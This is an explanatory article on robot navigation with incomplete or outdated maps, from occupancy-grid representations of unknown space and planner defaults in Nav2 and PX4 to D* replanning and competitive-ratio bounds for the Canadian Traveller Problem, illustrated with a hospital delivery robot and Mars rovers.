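# How robots should act where their maps are missing or unverified

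## Unmapped and unverified places, and the choice a robot faces

Navigation with incomplete maps is the part of robotics that deals with how a machine should move when its map omits the space ahead or describes it badly. The problem arises for every embodied agent, meaning any system that senses and moves in a physical or simulated space, such as a delivery robot, a drone, a Mars rover or a driverless car. Some build a map as they go and others start with one that people made earlier, but both kinds of map have gaps and mistakes, and the machine has to decide what to do when its route reaches one.

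Hospital delivery robots face the problem on a small scale. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of embodied AI in healthcare, reports that they carry samples, meals, medicines and supplies. They share corridors and lifts with people. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) point out in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* that a robot that travels on its own can still need staff to load it, confirm receipt or recover it when a delivery fails.

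Suppose one of these robots leaves the pharmacy with medicine for a ward. At the first junction, it can take a 100 m route that it has mapped and driven many times, or a 40 m corridor that it has not mapped. The corridor is a blank strip on its map between the junction and the ward, because the technicians who mapped the floor drove past the entrance. It may be clear, or it may contain parked beds or a flight of steps going down, and the robot has no observations that would show which.

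### How a mobile robot works

A mobile robot runs a loop of four steps. Its sensors, often a laser scanner or a depth camera, measure the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. Software adds those measurements to a map, using an estimate of the robot's position. A planner then searches the map for a route to the goal, and a controller turns the next stretch of that route into motor commands. The robot moves a little, and the loop repeats.

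Nav2, an open-source navigation framework used by more than 300 companies, packages these steps for ground robots. For example, *ORB* (2025), an operating-room logistics robot, combines Nav2 with an onboard laser scanner. The planner in such a system searches only the map, so it can plan a route through a wall that is missing from the map, and it won't plan one through an open doorway that the map shows as solid.

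The usual map for this purpose is the occupancy grid, which divides space into small cells and holds for each an estimate of whether it is free or occupied. In Nav2's *Costmap 2D* settings, a cell is 10 cm across by default. A laser beam that crosses the room and hits a cupboard supplies evidence that the cells along its path are free and that the cell where it ends is occupied. It supplies nothing about the cells behind the cupboard. If no other reading covers them, they stay unknown: cells with no usable evidence either way. (Many grids store a probability in each cell, which new readings push up or down, and derive the three states from it.)

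*Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (2025) draws the three states as white for free, black for occupied and grey for unknown. The white cells, which observation supports as free, make up the known-free space. The frontier is the line where white meets grey. As a robot explores, the white and black areas grow and the grey area shrinks. Drones use the same scheme with small cubes instead of squares, because they must also account for what is above and below them.

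"Unknown" describes the map, since each cell of the blank corridor is already either empty or occupied when the robot reaches the junction, but the robot cannot tell which. *FASTER* (2020), a paper on drone flight, makes this explicit by dividing unknown space into a part that is actually free and a part that is actually occupied. It also counts everything beyond the map's edge as unknown.

### Four ways a place can lack support

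The robot has never observed the corridor, so the corridor is an unmapped region, meaning space for which the agent's map holds no observation. Roboticists also use other names for such space. The grid correctly marks the corridor's cells as unknown (grey), so any rule about unknown cells will apply to them.

A place can also be hidden from the robot's sensors at the moment. If the robot turns into the corridor and finds a linen trolley against the wall, its laser reveals most of the floor but not the part behind the trolley. This is occlusion, in which something nearer to the sensor hides part of the scene. A narrow field of view can also hide space, even with nothing in the way. *FLAP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes drones that climb into space overhead that their cameras, with a limited vertical view, have not yet covered. Unlike the rest of the unmapped corridor, hidden space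 may become visible after a small change of position or angle. The robot may also have seen the hidden space an hour ago, in which case the map still shows it as free even though a person could now be standing there.

Other places have been observed, but the observations are doubtful. A glass door lets some laser beams through and reflects others, so the same cells can look free in one scan and occupied in the next. *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps* (2022) separates cells of uncertain occupancy from unknown cells, and notes that the traditional approach classes the uncertain ones as free or occupied before planning. This removes the doubt from the map without resolving it. The ground can be in doubt as well as the obstacles on it. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) notes that terrain whose shape looks passable to a rover's stereo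 cameras may still make the wheels slip badly.

Finally, a place the robot mapped well may have changed since. *LAMP* (2020) deals with robots that repeat trips through the same environment and sometimes find a planned path blocked. If a porter leaves a bed across the 100 m route, a three-state grid still shows the cells under the bed as free until the robot comes close enough to scan them again. A rule for unknown cells doesn't help, because none of the cells on the route are marked unknown.

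Doubtful places and changed places are both unverified regions, because the map describes them on evidence that is too weak, too old or contradicted. The choice at the junction is therefore less one-sided than it first looks. Although the robot has no evidence about the short corridor, its evidence about the long route is only as recent as its last trip.

### Three default assumptions

A planner needs some value for the cells it knows nothing about, and there are three broad choices.

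An optimistic planner makes the freespace assumption, treating unknown cells as free until shown otherwise. It sends the hospital robot down the 40 m corridor and replans from there if something is in the way. By default, Nav2's grid treats unknown space as free, and *NavFn Planner*, one of Nav2's route planners, allows routes through it. This keeps the robot moving towards its goal with little computation. According to *An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (2018), the assumption works in uncluttered surroundings, where most unknown space is free, but works less well as obstacles become denser and the sensor's view narrower.

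A pessimistic planner treats unknown cells as blocked until the robot has observed them to be free, so it sends the hospital robot round by the 100 m route. The robot could still extend its known-free space into the corridor by looking in from the junction, but the rule doesn't require it to look. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption safe but too cautious, and note that it can trap robots in dead ends of their own making. *Learning-based 3D Occupancy Prediction for Autonomous Navigation in Occluded Environments* (2020) calls this default "conservative" and the opposite one "aggressive", terms that describe the robot's outward behaviour reasonably well.

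Some planners fall between these, allowing routes through unknown space but penalising them. In the modified rover software that Chiu and colleagues tested, unseen cells start with a preset average hazard rating. Zhang and colleagues add a fixed penalty when a route first passes from known-safe into unknown space. The hospital robot would choose the corridor if the penalty were less than 60 m and the detour if it were more. The difficulty is then choosing the size of the penalty and, ideally, justifying it.

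A robot can use more than one assumption about unknown space. The 2018 drone system treats unknown space as free inside a sphere slightly larger than the drone, and as occupied in a wider sphere around it. Without the inner sphere, a drone that cannot see the space right around its body would count itself as already in collision. A robot can also use one assumption to choose a route and another to follow it. In *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a drone uses an optimistic route to decide where to head, but moves only where it has already observed the whole volume that its body and safety margin need. A robot with that kind of planner would choose the hospital corridor but would not enter any part of it that it had not yet observed.

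### What the robot can do

The default settles how the map treats the blank strip. It leaves open what the robot does on reaching it.

The robot can enter slowly enough to stop within the stretch of floor it can see. People can also set limits in advance by drawing zones on the map that cap a robot's speed or keep it out, as Nav2's *Environmental Representation* page describes. The robot can take the detour instead. It can look first, by driving to the mouth of the corridor and pointing its sensors down it, perhaps from a little to one side to see past the trolley. It can predict what lies ahead from what it has already seen, since two parallel walls and a level floor usually continue. Or it can stop and report to a person who may know the building.

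These responses combine easily. A sensible robot might look, find the first 15 m clear, go in slowly and come back out if a bed blocks the far end. NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed on Mars in 2004, combined two of them. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) explains that when no path ahead scored well enough in autonomous driving, the rover took more pictures facing away from its goal. If the best path was still too poor, the drive ended, and people on Earth used the day's images to plan the next drive.

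### Two errors

Any of these policies can fail in two ways, by letting the robot enter a dangerous place or by keeping it out of a safe one.

*RAPTOR* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates dangerous entry with a drone that flies close along a wall to save energy and then turns the corner. Its planned path is free of collisions on the map throughout, but from beside the wall the drone can see very little of the space behind the corner. It detects an obstacle there only after the turn, when the obstacle is already very near.

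The hospital robot could refuse needlessly on a day when a closed fire door blocks the 100 m route and the 40 m corridor is empty. If it treats unknown cells as blocked and has no instruction to explore them, it finds no route and stays at the junction with the medicine undelivered.

Entering a dangerous place can injure someone, break the robot, or force a member of staff to leave other work to fetch it. Refusing to enter does less harm each time, but that harm is easier to overlook. On an ordinary day, the detour takes the hospital robot just over a minute longer at 54 m per minute, the speed Siwek and Świetlicka assumed for their simulated robots. The robot loses that time on every trip and cannot use it to serve another request. Stopping also causes problems, since a stationary robot takes up corridor space and may need a person to release it.

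Needless detours are also harder to notice than collisions. A collision leaves evidence, such as a dent, a fault code and probably a complaint. When a robot avoids a corridor that was clear, it still completes the delivery, and nobody learns that the detour was unnecessary. The robot also gathers no readings from the corridor, so the map doesn't improve. Unless someone intervenes, a default of avoiding unmapped or unverified places can keep them that way. This is a reason to be wary of judging a robot's caution by its collision record alone.

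### Why a medicine round and a Mars rover differ

How the two errors compare depends on what the robot carries, and on whether anyone can undo a mistake.

Many late doses do little harm, but some do a great deal. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service notes that there is no universally agreed definition of a time-critical medicine. A common one, used in the Sydney health district SESLHD's procedure *Timely Administration of Medicines*, covers medicines that may harm the patient or lose their effect if given more than 30 minutes early or late. Drugs for Parkinson's disease are an example. *Reducing delays in time-critical medications for Parkinson’s disease* (Fisher and Scott, 2026) reports that patients' symptoms can deteriorate in hospital, often because of late or incorrect doses, and describes an aim of giving 95% of doses within 30 minutes of the prescribed time. A minute's detour hardly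 matters against a 30-minute limit, but a robot that stops at a junction and waits for someone to notice could use up all 30 minutes. If it instead enters the corridor slowly and gets stuck behind a bed, a nurse can walk over and take the medicine out.

Radio signals take between 8 and 42 minutes to travel to a Mars rover and back. Biesiadecki and colleagues write that this delay, limited bandwidth and the inability to repair hardware forced them to design a more conservative vehicle. Chiu and colleagues call recovery from a mobility failure on another planet "impossible". Wrongly entering an area can therefore end the mission, while wrongly refusing to enter usually delays it by a day.

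A rover's time on Mars is also limited. Spirit and Opportunity could drive for at most about four hours a day on solar power, and checking the ground for hazards cut their top speed from 124 m an hour to between 10 and 36. A rover that refused to cross any ground it had not yet examined up close would never leave its landing site. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Perseverance rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. The stricter default for a rover therefore means requiring more evidence before driving onto a patch of ground, and being ready to end the day's drive when that evidence is poor.

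Urgent medicine gives the hospital robot a strong reason to keep moving, but a much weaker reason to enter the corridor blind when a mapped route is open and takes a minute longer. If the robot rushes in and falls down the steps, the dose will arrive later than it would have by the long route, if it arrives at all. The same robot carrying clean linen would have even less reason to take the risk.

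## How a map records what has not been observed

The hospital robot can take care in the unobserved corridor only if its map marks the corridor as unobserved, and maps often don't. The usual way of storing occupancy can give an unobserved cell the same number as a cell with a hundred contradictory readings. Some widely used software also marks unknown cells as free before the planner starts.

### The log-odds update

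An occupancy grid usually stores the probability p that each cell contains an obstacle. *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that search outdoor areas for hazards, describes Bayesian log-odds fusion as the typical way to update p.

The method starts from a prior, which is the probability a cell has before any reading. With nothing else to go on, this is normally 0.5. The software converts it to odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 1, and takes the natural logarithm, which gives 0. Each new reading then adds a number to the total:

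new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [ P(reading if occupied) / P(reading if free) ]

Suppose a laser beam is four times as likely to pass through a cell when the cell is free as when it is occupied. The ratio is 1/4 and its logarithm is −1.39, so each reading in which the beam passes through lowers the total by 1.39. Converting the total back into a probability gives the following:

| "Free" readings so far | Odds of an obstacle | Log-odds | Probability of an obstacle |
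|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | −2.77 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 to 64 | −4.16 | 0.015 |

Addition is fast, which matters when each laser beam updates every cell along its path. But the method assumes that the cell doesn't change and that each reading errs independently. A parked robot that takes ten scans from one spot will lower the probability that a cell is occupied to about one in a million, although the tenth scan probably adds very little information to the first. To guard against this, Kafkasyali and colleagues' software counts repeated "nothing here" results from a single camera frame only once and caps the total evidence that a cell can hold.

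The update has another weakness that matters more here, which is that it can give a cell with conflicting readings the same probability as an unobserved cell. If one beam passes through a cell in the glass door from the previous section, it lowers the cell's log-odds by 1.39. If the next beam reflects, it raises them by 1.39. The log-odds are then 0 again and the probability is 0.5, where an unobserved cell starts. Fifty readings of each kind give the same result.

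A planner that reads only the probability therefore cannot distinguish the glass door from the blank corridor, though the robot should respond to them differently. The robot would learn most of what it needs to know about the corridor from one look. More laser scans of the glass would probably produce more conflicting readings, so a different sensor or a person would help more.

### Labels and counts

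The simplest fix is to store "unknown" as a separate label. OctoMap, a widely used 3D mapping library, does this, as Mao, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Parallel OctoMapping*. It stores space as a tree in which a large cube splits into eight smaller ones, which split again where the map needs detail. A cube that no beam has reached has no entry, while the glass door has an entry with a value of 0.5.

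However, a single reading is enough to remove the unknown label. A cell that one beam grazed at the limit of the sensor's range counts as observed, just like a cell that the robot has scanned from every side.

*STEP* (2023), an off-road navigation system, makes a finer distinction by counting how often the robot has had an unobstructed view of each cell. It also records where the robot was for each view and checks whether those positions are far enough apart. The purpose is to find holes and drops, which a robot can easily miss from one angle however many times it looks.

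SAFARI keeps two counts for each cell, one of "hits" that suggest a hazard and one of "misses" that suggest there is none. Both start at 1. If H is the number of hits and M the number of misses, the estimated hit rate is H / (H + M), which is 0.5 for a new cell. It is also 0.5 after one full hit and one full miss, so Kafkasyali and colleagues add a measure of uncertainty, the variance of a Beta distribution:

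variance = H × M / [ (H + M)² × (H + M + 1) ]

This gives 0.083 for the unseen cell, 0.05 after one hit and one miss, and 0.011 after ten of each. The software also calculates how much the variance should fall with one more observation, and uses the result to decide where to look next. By this measure, another look at the unseen cell is worth nearly 60 times as much as another look at the cell with ten of each. (In practice most readings count for less than a full hit or miss.)

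Whether a camera frame counts as a miss depends on the size of the object the robot is looking for. A frame that would have shown a dustbin 6 m away might not have shown a bottle. SAFARI therefore keeps separate miss counts for five object sizes, with radii from 5 cm to 1.2 m. A distant view of a cell rules out only objects large enough to have been visible.

The team tested this on a four-legged robot in 11 outdoor missions. In one roadside mission, with the expected radius set to 20 cm, the robot covered 99.9% of the accessible area and found all eight objects the team had placed there. With the radius set to 1.2 m, it again covered 99.9% and finished about three minutes sooner, but found only four objects. The size of the effect is uncertain, because this compares one run at each setting and some other runs at 20 cm found only six objects. But the two coverage figures are nearly identical,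 so "observed" means little without a statement of what the observation could have detected.

### Separating ignorance from conflict

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed evidence theory in the 1960s and 1970s. In a map that uses it, each cell stores shares for "free", "occupied" and "either" that add up to 1. The share for "either" represents ignorance, so it is 1 in a cell that has not been observed. One version of the theory adds a fourth share for conflict between evidence for "free" and evidence for "occupied".

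Suppose a "free" reading puts 0.6 on "free" and 0.4 on "either", and an "occupied" reading puts 0.6 on "occupied" and 0.4 on "either". Splitting the 0.4 evenly between "free" and "occupied" would give 0.8 against 0.2, the same 4 to 1 ratio as before. To combine the two readings, the software multiplies each share of the first by each share of the second. "Free" with "either" gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for "free", and "either" with "occupied" gives 0.24 for "occupied". "Either" with "either" leaves 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 as ignorance. "Free" with "occupied" gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which counts as conflict.

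| Readings | Free | Occupied | Ignorance | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One "free", one "occupied" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Five of each | 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.98 |

A log-odds grid would store 0.5 in all three rows. Here the blank corridor corresponds to the first row, and the glass door moves towards the last.

Dempster's original rule then removes the conflict and scales up the other shares until they add to 1 again. After one reading of each kind, the shares are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. These no longer show that the readings disagreed, so a mapmaker who wants to keep the conflict has to store it before rescaling.

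The method needs more memory than storing a single probability, and someone has to choose the shares each sensor reading contributes. It also doesn't identify the cause of a conflict, which could be glass, an error in the robot's estimate of its own position, or a person who walked through the cell between two scans.

### How software turns unknown into free

Whichever method a map uses, its unknown label helps only if it is still present when the planner runs. Nav2's optimistic defaults, described earlier, come from two settings. The first, `track_unknown_space`, applies when the software builds the planning grid and defaults to false, which removes the label. The second, `allow_unknown`, applies later, in Nav2's NavFn route planner, and defaults to true.

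In the source code of Nav2's Humble release, the planner gives a cell that is still unknown at that point the highest cost a route may cross if `allow_unknown` is on, and treats the cell as an obstacle if the setting is off. The two settings combine as follows.

| `track_unknown_space` | `allow_unknown` | Effect on an unknown cell |
|---|---|---|
| false (default) | true (default) | Treated as free |
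| false | false | Still treated as free |
| true | true | Passable, at the highest passable cost |
| true | false | Treated as an obstacle |

The settings in the second row can mislead a technician who wants a cautious robot. Turning off `allow_unknown` does not keep the robot out of unmapped corridors if the grid has already converted them to free space, because the planner has no unknown cells left to avoid. The older code in ROS, the open-source robotics software that Nav2 builds on, does the same conversion. When tracking is off, the function that reads a stored map returns "free space" for an unknown value.

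With the default settings, the hospital robot takes the 40 m corridor. With tracking on and `allow_unknown` still true, it takes the 100 m route if the highest passable cost is more than 2.5 times the cost of open floor. A configuration file can override either default, so the defaults matter most where nobody has made a deliberate choice. Another ROS planner makes that choice easier to see because a single setting labels unknown cells "lethal", "expensive" or "free".

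Saving and reloading a map can also turn observed cells into unknown ones. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains that the default mode for loading a map image uses two thresholds. Cells darker than one become occupied, cells lighter than the other become free, and those in between become unknown. A glass door cell with a hundred contradictory readings can therefore load as unknown, just like a cell that was never observed.

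Drone software can have the opposite default. The *Collision Prevention* page for PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes an optional feature that slows a piloted drone near obstacles. The feature divides the space around the drone into 72 sectors and records for each one either a distance and the time of the reading, or that there is no data. The setting `CP_GO_NO_DATA` is 0 by default, which prevents the drone from moving towards a sector without data, so a drone with no rear sensor cannot fly backwards.

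Setting it to 1 allows those movements, including when a sensor fails. The failed sensor's readings expire, its sectors go back to "no data", and the drone can fly into them without any limit. PX4 warns users about this. Someone who enables the setting because the drone has no rear sensor may not realise that it also lets the drone fly forward after the front sensor fails.

### Two systems with opposite starting values

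Research systems from 2026 also differ in whether they distinguish free space from unknown space. Parallel OctoMapping builds an OctoMap-style tree and copies the result into a simpler grid for route planning. Every cell in that grid starts as unoccupied and changes only when sensor points mark it, so the planner doesn't receive OctoMap's distinction between free and unknown space.

This suits the problem that Mao and colleagues address. Ordinary grids mark a whole cell as occupied even when an obstacle touches only a corner of it, which can close a narrow passage. Their method examines where the points lie within each cell, and in random test worlds it left up to about 10% more navigable space than an ordinary grid. Those worlds had sample points on the surfaces of all the obstacles, so a cell without points was empty. When a robot has explored only part of a building, a cell without points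 may instead be one it has not yet observed.

In *RAEM* (Yuan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a four-legged robot explores buildings with several floors using a local 3D grid in which every cell starts as unknown. The software rules out direct travel between two points if any part of the straight line between them meets an occupied or unknown cell.

The strict rule can strand a robot at stairs it could climb. From the bottom of a staircase, a sensor mounted low on the robot views the upper steps at a shallow angle, so it collects only scattered points. The gaps between them break up the robot's network of possible routes. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a second search that goes cell by cell through ground the robot could step on, and they widen that ground by one cell sideways where there is support underneath. As the robot climbs, it collects more points and the ordinary network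 recovers.

### Marking unseen ground as free

Even a strict planner depends on the map marking the right cells as unknown, and an off-road robot's map can get this wrong. Ray tracing, which marks the cells along a laser beam as free, is reasonable on a level floor. But a beam sent from below a hill can pass over its flat top and hit a tall structure behind it. A two-dimensional grid records only the beam's horizontal path, so it marks the hilltop as free although the sensor has observed only the air above it.

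*RAMP* (Sharma, Everett and colleagues, 2022) tested the consequences in simulation. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 5 m/s had to climb a 30° slope and reach a goal near the back of the hilltop, which was scattered with rocks large enough to block it. Using a ray-traced map, the robot failed in almost all of 50 trials when unknown cells were treated as free, and still failed in 84% when they were treated as impenetrable. Treating unknown cells as impenetrable had little effect because the map had already marked the hilltop as free, and the robot drove up at full speed.

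RAMP's mapping software sorts laser points into ground and obstacles, then marks only a small circle around each ground point as free. Everything else stays unknown unless an obstacle point marks it. With this map, the robot stopped hitting the rocks, but it didn't reliably reach the goal. The planner confined its route to the short stretch of known ground, which made the robot slow down and turn on the slope, and sometimes slide or tip over. The full RAMP system also changes the planner, letting the robot enter unknown space at low speed and making it avoid turns on slopes. At the middle caution setting, the robot reached the goal in all 50 trials.

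Requiring ground points leaves gaps in the map. Far from the robot, the laser points are too widely spaced for the circles to meet, and a tilt of the body can make whole sectors unknown again. Sharma and colleagues fill these gaps with what the robot recorded there earlier.

Indoor maps can have a similar fault. *RTAB-Map as an Open-Source Lidar and Visual SLAM Library* (2024) found that two-dimensional ray tracing wrongly cleared some obstacles beside doors from the map. But without ray tracing, a stereo camera produced a map with almost no free cells, because it cannot measure untextured floor.

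### When the place has changed

Filling gaps from memory assumes that the place is still as the robot left it. An occupancy grid relies on the same assumption, so it can be slow to register a change. Suppose the hospital robot has collected 200 "free" readings for the floor where a porter has now left a bed. If each reading shifts the odds by a factor of 4 and the robot scans ten times a second, it must observe the bed for 20 seconds before the probability of an obstacle returns to 0.5.

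OctoMap shortens this delay by limiting how far the log-odds can go in either direction. If the limit corresponds to three "free" readings, three "occupied" readings bring the cell back to 0.5 and a fourth takes it to 0.8. But four wrong readings in a row have the same effect. Another approach is to gradually discount old evidence, so that the probability drifts back towards 0.5. A cell the robot last saw a month ago then looks like one it has never seen, unless the map also stores the time of each cell's last reading.

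A driverless car faces the same problem on a larger scale if it relies on a detailed stored map of lanes, crossings and signs. The car works out its position on the map, then its software projects the stored features into the camera image, or into a view from above, and compares them with what the sensors detect. If the map shows a crossing but the camera doesn't detect one, the road may have changed, the paint may have worn away, a lorry may be hiding the crossing, or the car's estimate of its position may be slightly off.

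Real map changes are rare, so it is hard to train a model to detect them. For the 2021 Trust but Verify dataset, John Lambert and James Hays searched months of driving by a fleet of automated cars and assembled about 1,000 recordings, around 200 of which contain a real change. They trained their models largely on falsified maps, for instance by deleting a crossing from the map while leaving the camera images unchanged. These models could also detect real changes.

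In ordinary driving, a car would meet far fewer changes than one recording in five, so a larger share of a detector's warnings would be false. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 stretches of road has changed since the map was made, and that a detector flags 90% of the changed stretches and 5% of the unchanged ones. Among 100,000 stretches, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct.

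The log-odds update combines repeated warnings by addition. The prior of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to log-odds of −6.9, and each warning adds ln(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.9. The probability of a change is about 0.02 after one warning, 0.24 after two, and 0.85 after three. As before, this calculation holds only if the errors are independent, so warnings from three cars on different days are much better evidence than warnings from three frames taken behind the same lorry.

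A fleet can wait for three cars to report a repainted lane, but the first car to reach a road that a crew closed an hour ago has no earlier warnings to rely on.

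## Choosing between an unmapped shortcut and a known detour

A robot with no warning of a closure has to commit to a route and correct itself later. The hospital robot must choose between 40 m of unmapped corridor and 100 m of mapped route.

### The corridor in numbers

Suppose that a bed may be blocking the corridor, and that the robot would discover it only after driving 30 m. It would then have to drive 30 m back and take the 100 m route, for a total of 160 m. If the corridor is clear, the trip is 40 m. With p as the probability of a blockage, the expected length of a trip that tries the shortcut first is:

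40 × (1 − p) + 160 × p = 40 + 120p

The robot travels 100 m on the detour, assuming for now that nothing blocks it. The shortcut is therefore shorter on average when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.2, the shortcut averages 64 m.

This also gives a way to set the penalty that some planners add when a route enters unknown space. Here the right penalty is 120p metres, which is 24 m at p = 0.2 and 60 m, the break-even value, at p = 0.5. An optimistic planner acts as if p were 0, and a pessimistic planner as if p were 1.

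The break-even probability depends on how early the robot discovers the blockage. If it finds the blockage after x metres, the expected length is 40 + (60 + 2x)p, and the shortcut is shorter on average when p is below 60 / (60 + 2x). That threshold is 0.43 if the bed is at the far end and 0.86 if it is 5 m in. If the robot can see the whole corridor from the junction, x is 0 and it can check the shortcut without travelling any extra distance.

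The choice also depends on how many times the robot will make the trip. Suppose it will make N deliveries, and the corridor is either open for all of them or blocked for all of them. Trying the corridor on the first trip wastes 60 m if it is blocked, but saves 60 m on every trip if it is open. The attempt is worthwhile on average when the probability p that the corridor is blocked is below N / (N + 1), so with nine deliveries the robot should try a corridor that is up to 90% likely to be blocked. This is a good argument for optimism if the only risk is wasted time.

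### Planning as if unknown space were free

Most robots don't have an estimate of p, and planning with the freespace assumption doesn't require one. The robot replans its shortest route whenever it detects an obstacle in the way. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (Koenig and Smirnov, 1997) calls this a popular technique.

With this procedure, the robot eventually reaches the goal or runs out of possible routes. Koenig (2002) points out in *Greedy On-Line Planning* that the robot always gains information, because each failed route reveals an obstacle that was missing from the map. Only a limited number of obstacles can be missing from a finite map.

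The difficulty in the early 1990s was computing time. Planning from scratch after every surprise meant searching a large map again and again, usually to change a small part of the route. Stentz (1994), in *Optimal and Efficient Path Planning for Partially-Known Environments*, introduced an algorithm called D* that repairs the old plan instead. (The name refers to A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, with D for "dynamic".)

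D* first searches outwards from the goal. It gives each cell it reaches an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal and a pointer for the robot to follow to the next cell. When the robot finds an obstacle, the estimates rise for cells whose pointers led through it. D* passes these increases back along the pointers until they reach cells with a lower-cost route around the obstacle, then redirects the pointers towards those cells. It stops as soon as the robot's own cell has a correct route, leaving distant parts of the map out of date.

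Stentz compared D* with a planner that replanned from scratch after each discovery, using five random environments of each size. On maps of 1,000 cells, D* was 1.67 times as fast. On maps of a million cells, it was about 229 times as fast, and the average computing time per trip fell from 51 minutes to 17 seconds.

*D\* Lite* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) later produced the same robot behaviour as D\* with a shorter, simpler algorithm. It also searches from the goal towards the robot. The goal stays put while the robot moves, so most distances from the last search remain valid. In the paper's simulations, it was at least as efficient as D\*.

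Stentz calls the routes from D* optimal, meaning each is the best given what the robot knows at that moment, but the whole journey can still be poor. In one of his examples, a simulated robot with no prior map and a sensor range of 20 cells crossed rough terrain of 450 by 450 cells. It passed a large central obstruction on the wrong side, entered a dead end and had to turn back. The journey's total traversal cost was about twice that of the best route on a complete map.

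### How far the robot might travel

Koenig and Smirnov showed that planning with the freespace assumption has good worst-case guarantees on some kinds of map, including grids, but is not worst-case optimal in general. They also proposed Basic-VECA, an alternative whose worst case stays within a user-chosen factor of the optimum.

Mudgal, Tovey and colleagues (2005), in *Bounds on the Travel Cost of a Mars Rover Prototype Search Heuristic*, tightened the bound on the total distance a robot travels using D*. They proved that this distance grows no faster than n log n on a grid of n cells, and no faster than n (log n)² on any other graph. An earlier bound was n^1.5. Enlarging a grid from 10,000 cells to a million multiplies the earlier bound by 1,000 and the new grid bound by 150.

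A robot that explores systematically, backing out of each dead end, needs at most about 2n moves on a map of n cells, but D* can need more. Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey proved in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* (2003) that the ratio of D*'s worst case to the best possible worst case grows at least as fast as log n / log log n. For a million cells, this expression is about 5, ignoring constant factors, which the proof doesn't specify. That is a small disadvantage for a method that usually heads straight for the goal.

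These bounds compare the distance the robot travels with the size of the map. They allow a robot to tour most of a building to reach a goal on the other side of a wall, even if there was a door 5 m away. To count that as a failure, we have to compare the journey with the best route in hindsight.

### The Canadian Traveller Problem

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis posed the standard version of this comparison, the Canadian Traveller Problem, in *Shortest paths without a map* (1991). A driver has a complete road map, but snow may have closed some roads. The driver learns whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. The aim is to minimize the ratio of the distance driven to the length of the shortest open route.

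Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that finding a strategy with a given worst-case ratio of distance traveled to the shortest open route is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The problem is still hard when each road has a known probability of being closed and the goal is the best average ratio. No known algorithm solves either version efficiently on large maps, so practical planners use approximations.

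Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues (2024), in *The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs*, recount an example by Westphal that shows a limit on what a strategy can guarantee when at most k roads are closed. The example has k + 1 identical, separate routes, of which only one is open. Suppose that four 40 m corridors lead to a hospital ward and that three have locked doors at the far end. A robot that tries them in a fixed order may find the open one last. It then drives the three locked corridors in both directions and the open one once, for a total of 280 m, while the best route is 40 m. The ratio is 7, or 2k + 1 with k = 3.

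If a map has at most k closures, a robot can keep its travel distance within 2k + 1 times the length of the shortest open route. It tries the shortest route that might still be open and returns to the start each time it finds a closure. No route it tries is longer than the shortest open route, so each failed attempt adds at most twice that length. No strategy without random choices can guarantee a better ratio on every map.

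Choosing at random helps because no arrangement of locked doors is bad for every order the robot might pick. If the robot tries the four corridors in random order, on average it meets 1.5 locked doors and drives 160 m, a ratio of 4. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023) reports that k + 1 is the lowest ratio any randomised strategy can guarantee, even when the routes are separate.

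When the freespace planner finds a closure, it continues from there instead of returning to the start, which can take it far in a bad direction. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) gives an example on a street grid where the goal is three blocks east. The traveller drives one block east and finds the streets ahead and to the south closed, so it turns north. At each crossing the next street east is closed too, and going one block further north always looks like the shortest remaining route. With k closures the traveller drives 2k + 1 blocks, so 50 closures lead to a drive of 101 blocks. Going one block south at the start would have given a route of five blocks.

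The example depends on there being many closures near a short trip. Chernyshev and colleagues cite an earlier result that the same planner's route is at most three times as long as the best route on a rectangular grid if there are few closures relative to the distance to the goal. On general road maps, the ratio between the two lengths can grow exponentially with k.

Their own strategy gives the traveller a distance budget, which doubles when an attempt fails, to keep it from persisting in one direction. On grids with blocks of equal length and no large holes, this keeps the ratio to the order of √k, and they prove that no strategy without random choices can achieve a lower order. Where street lengths vary widely, the ratio can again grow in proportion to k.

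Doubling also works when a robot can go either way round a ring of corridors but doesn't know which way leads through. It tries 1 m one way, returns, tries 2 m the other way, returns, tries 4 m the first way, and so on. If the way through is just beyond the point where it turned back at 8 m, the robot drives about 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) + 8 = 70 m to reach it, nearly nine times the direct distance. Beaudou and colleagues prove that 9 is the best ratio a strategy without random choices can guarantee on maps of this type.

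Drones face a harder version of the problem because they move in three dimensions. *Multidimensional online robot motion* proves that, in three dimensions, no strategy for a robot that finds obstacles by touch can limit how many times longer its route is than the shortest one. The proof uses many narrow passages packed together, with all but one blocked. A limit is possible if the robot's route is instead compared with the shortest route that leaves a minimum clearance around the robot.

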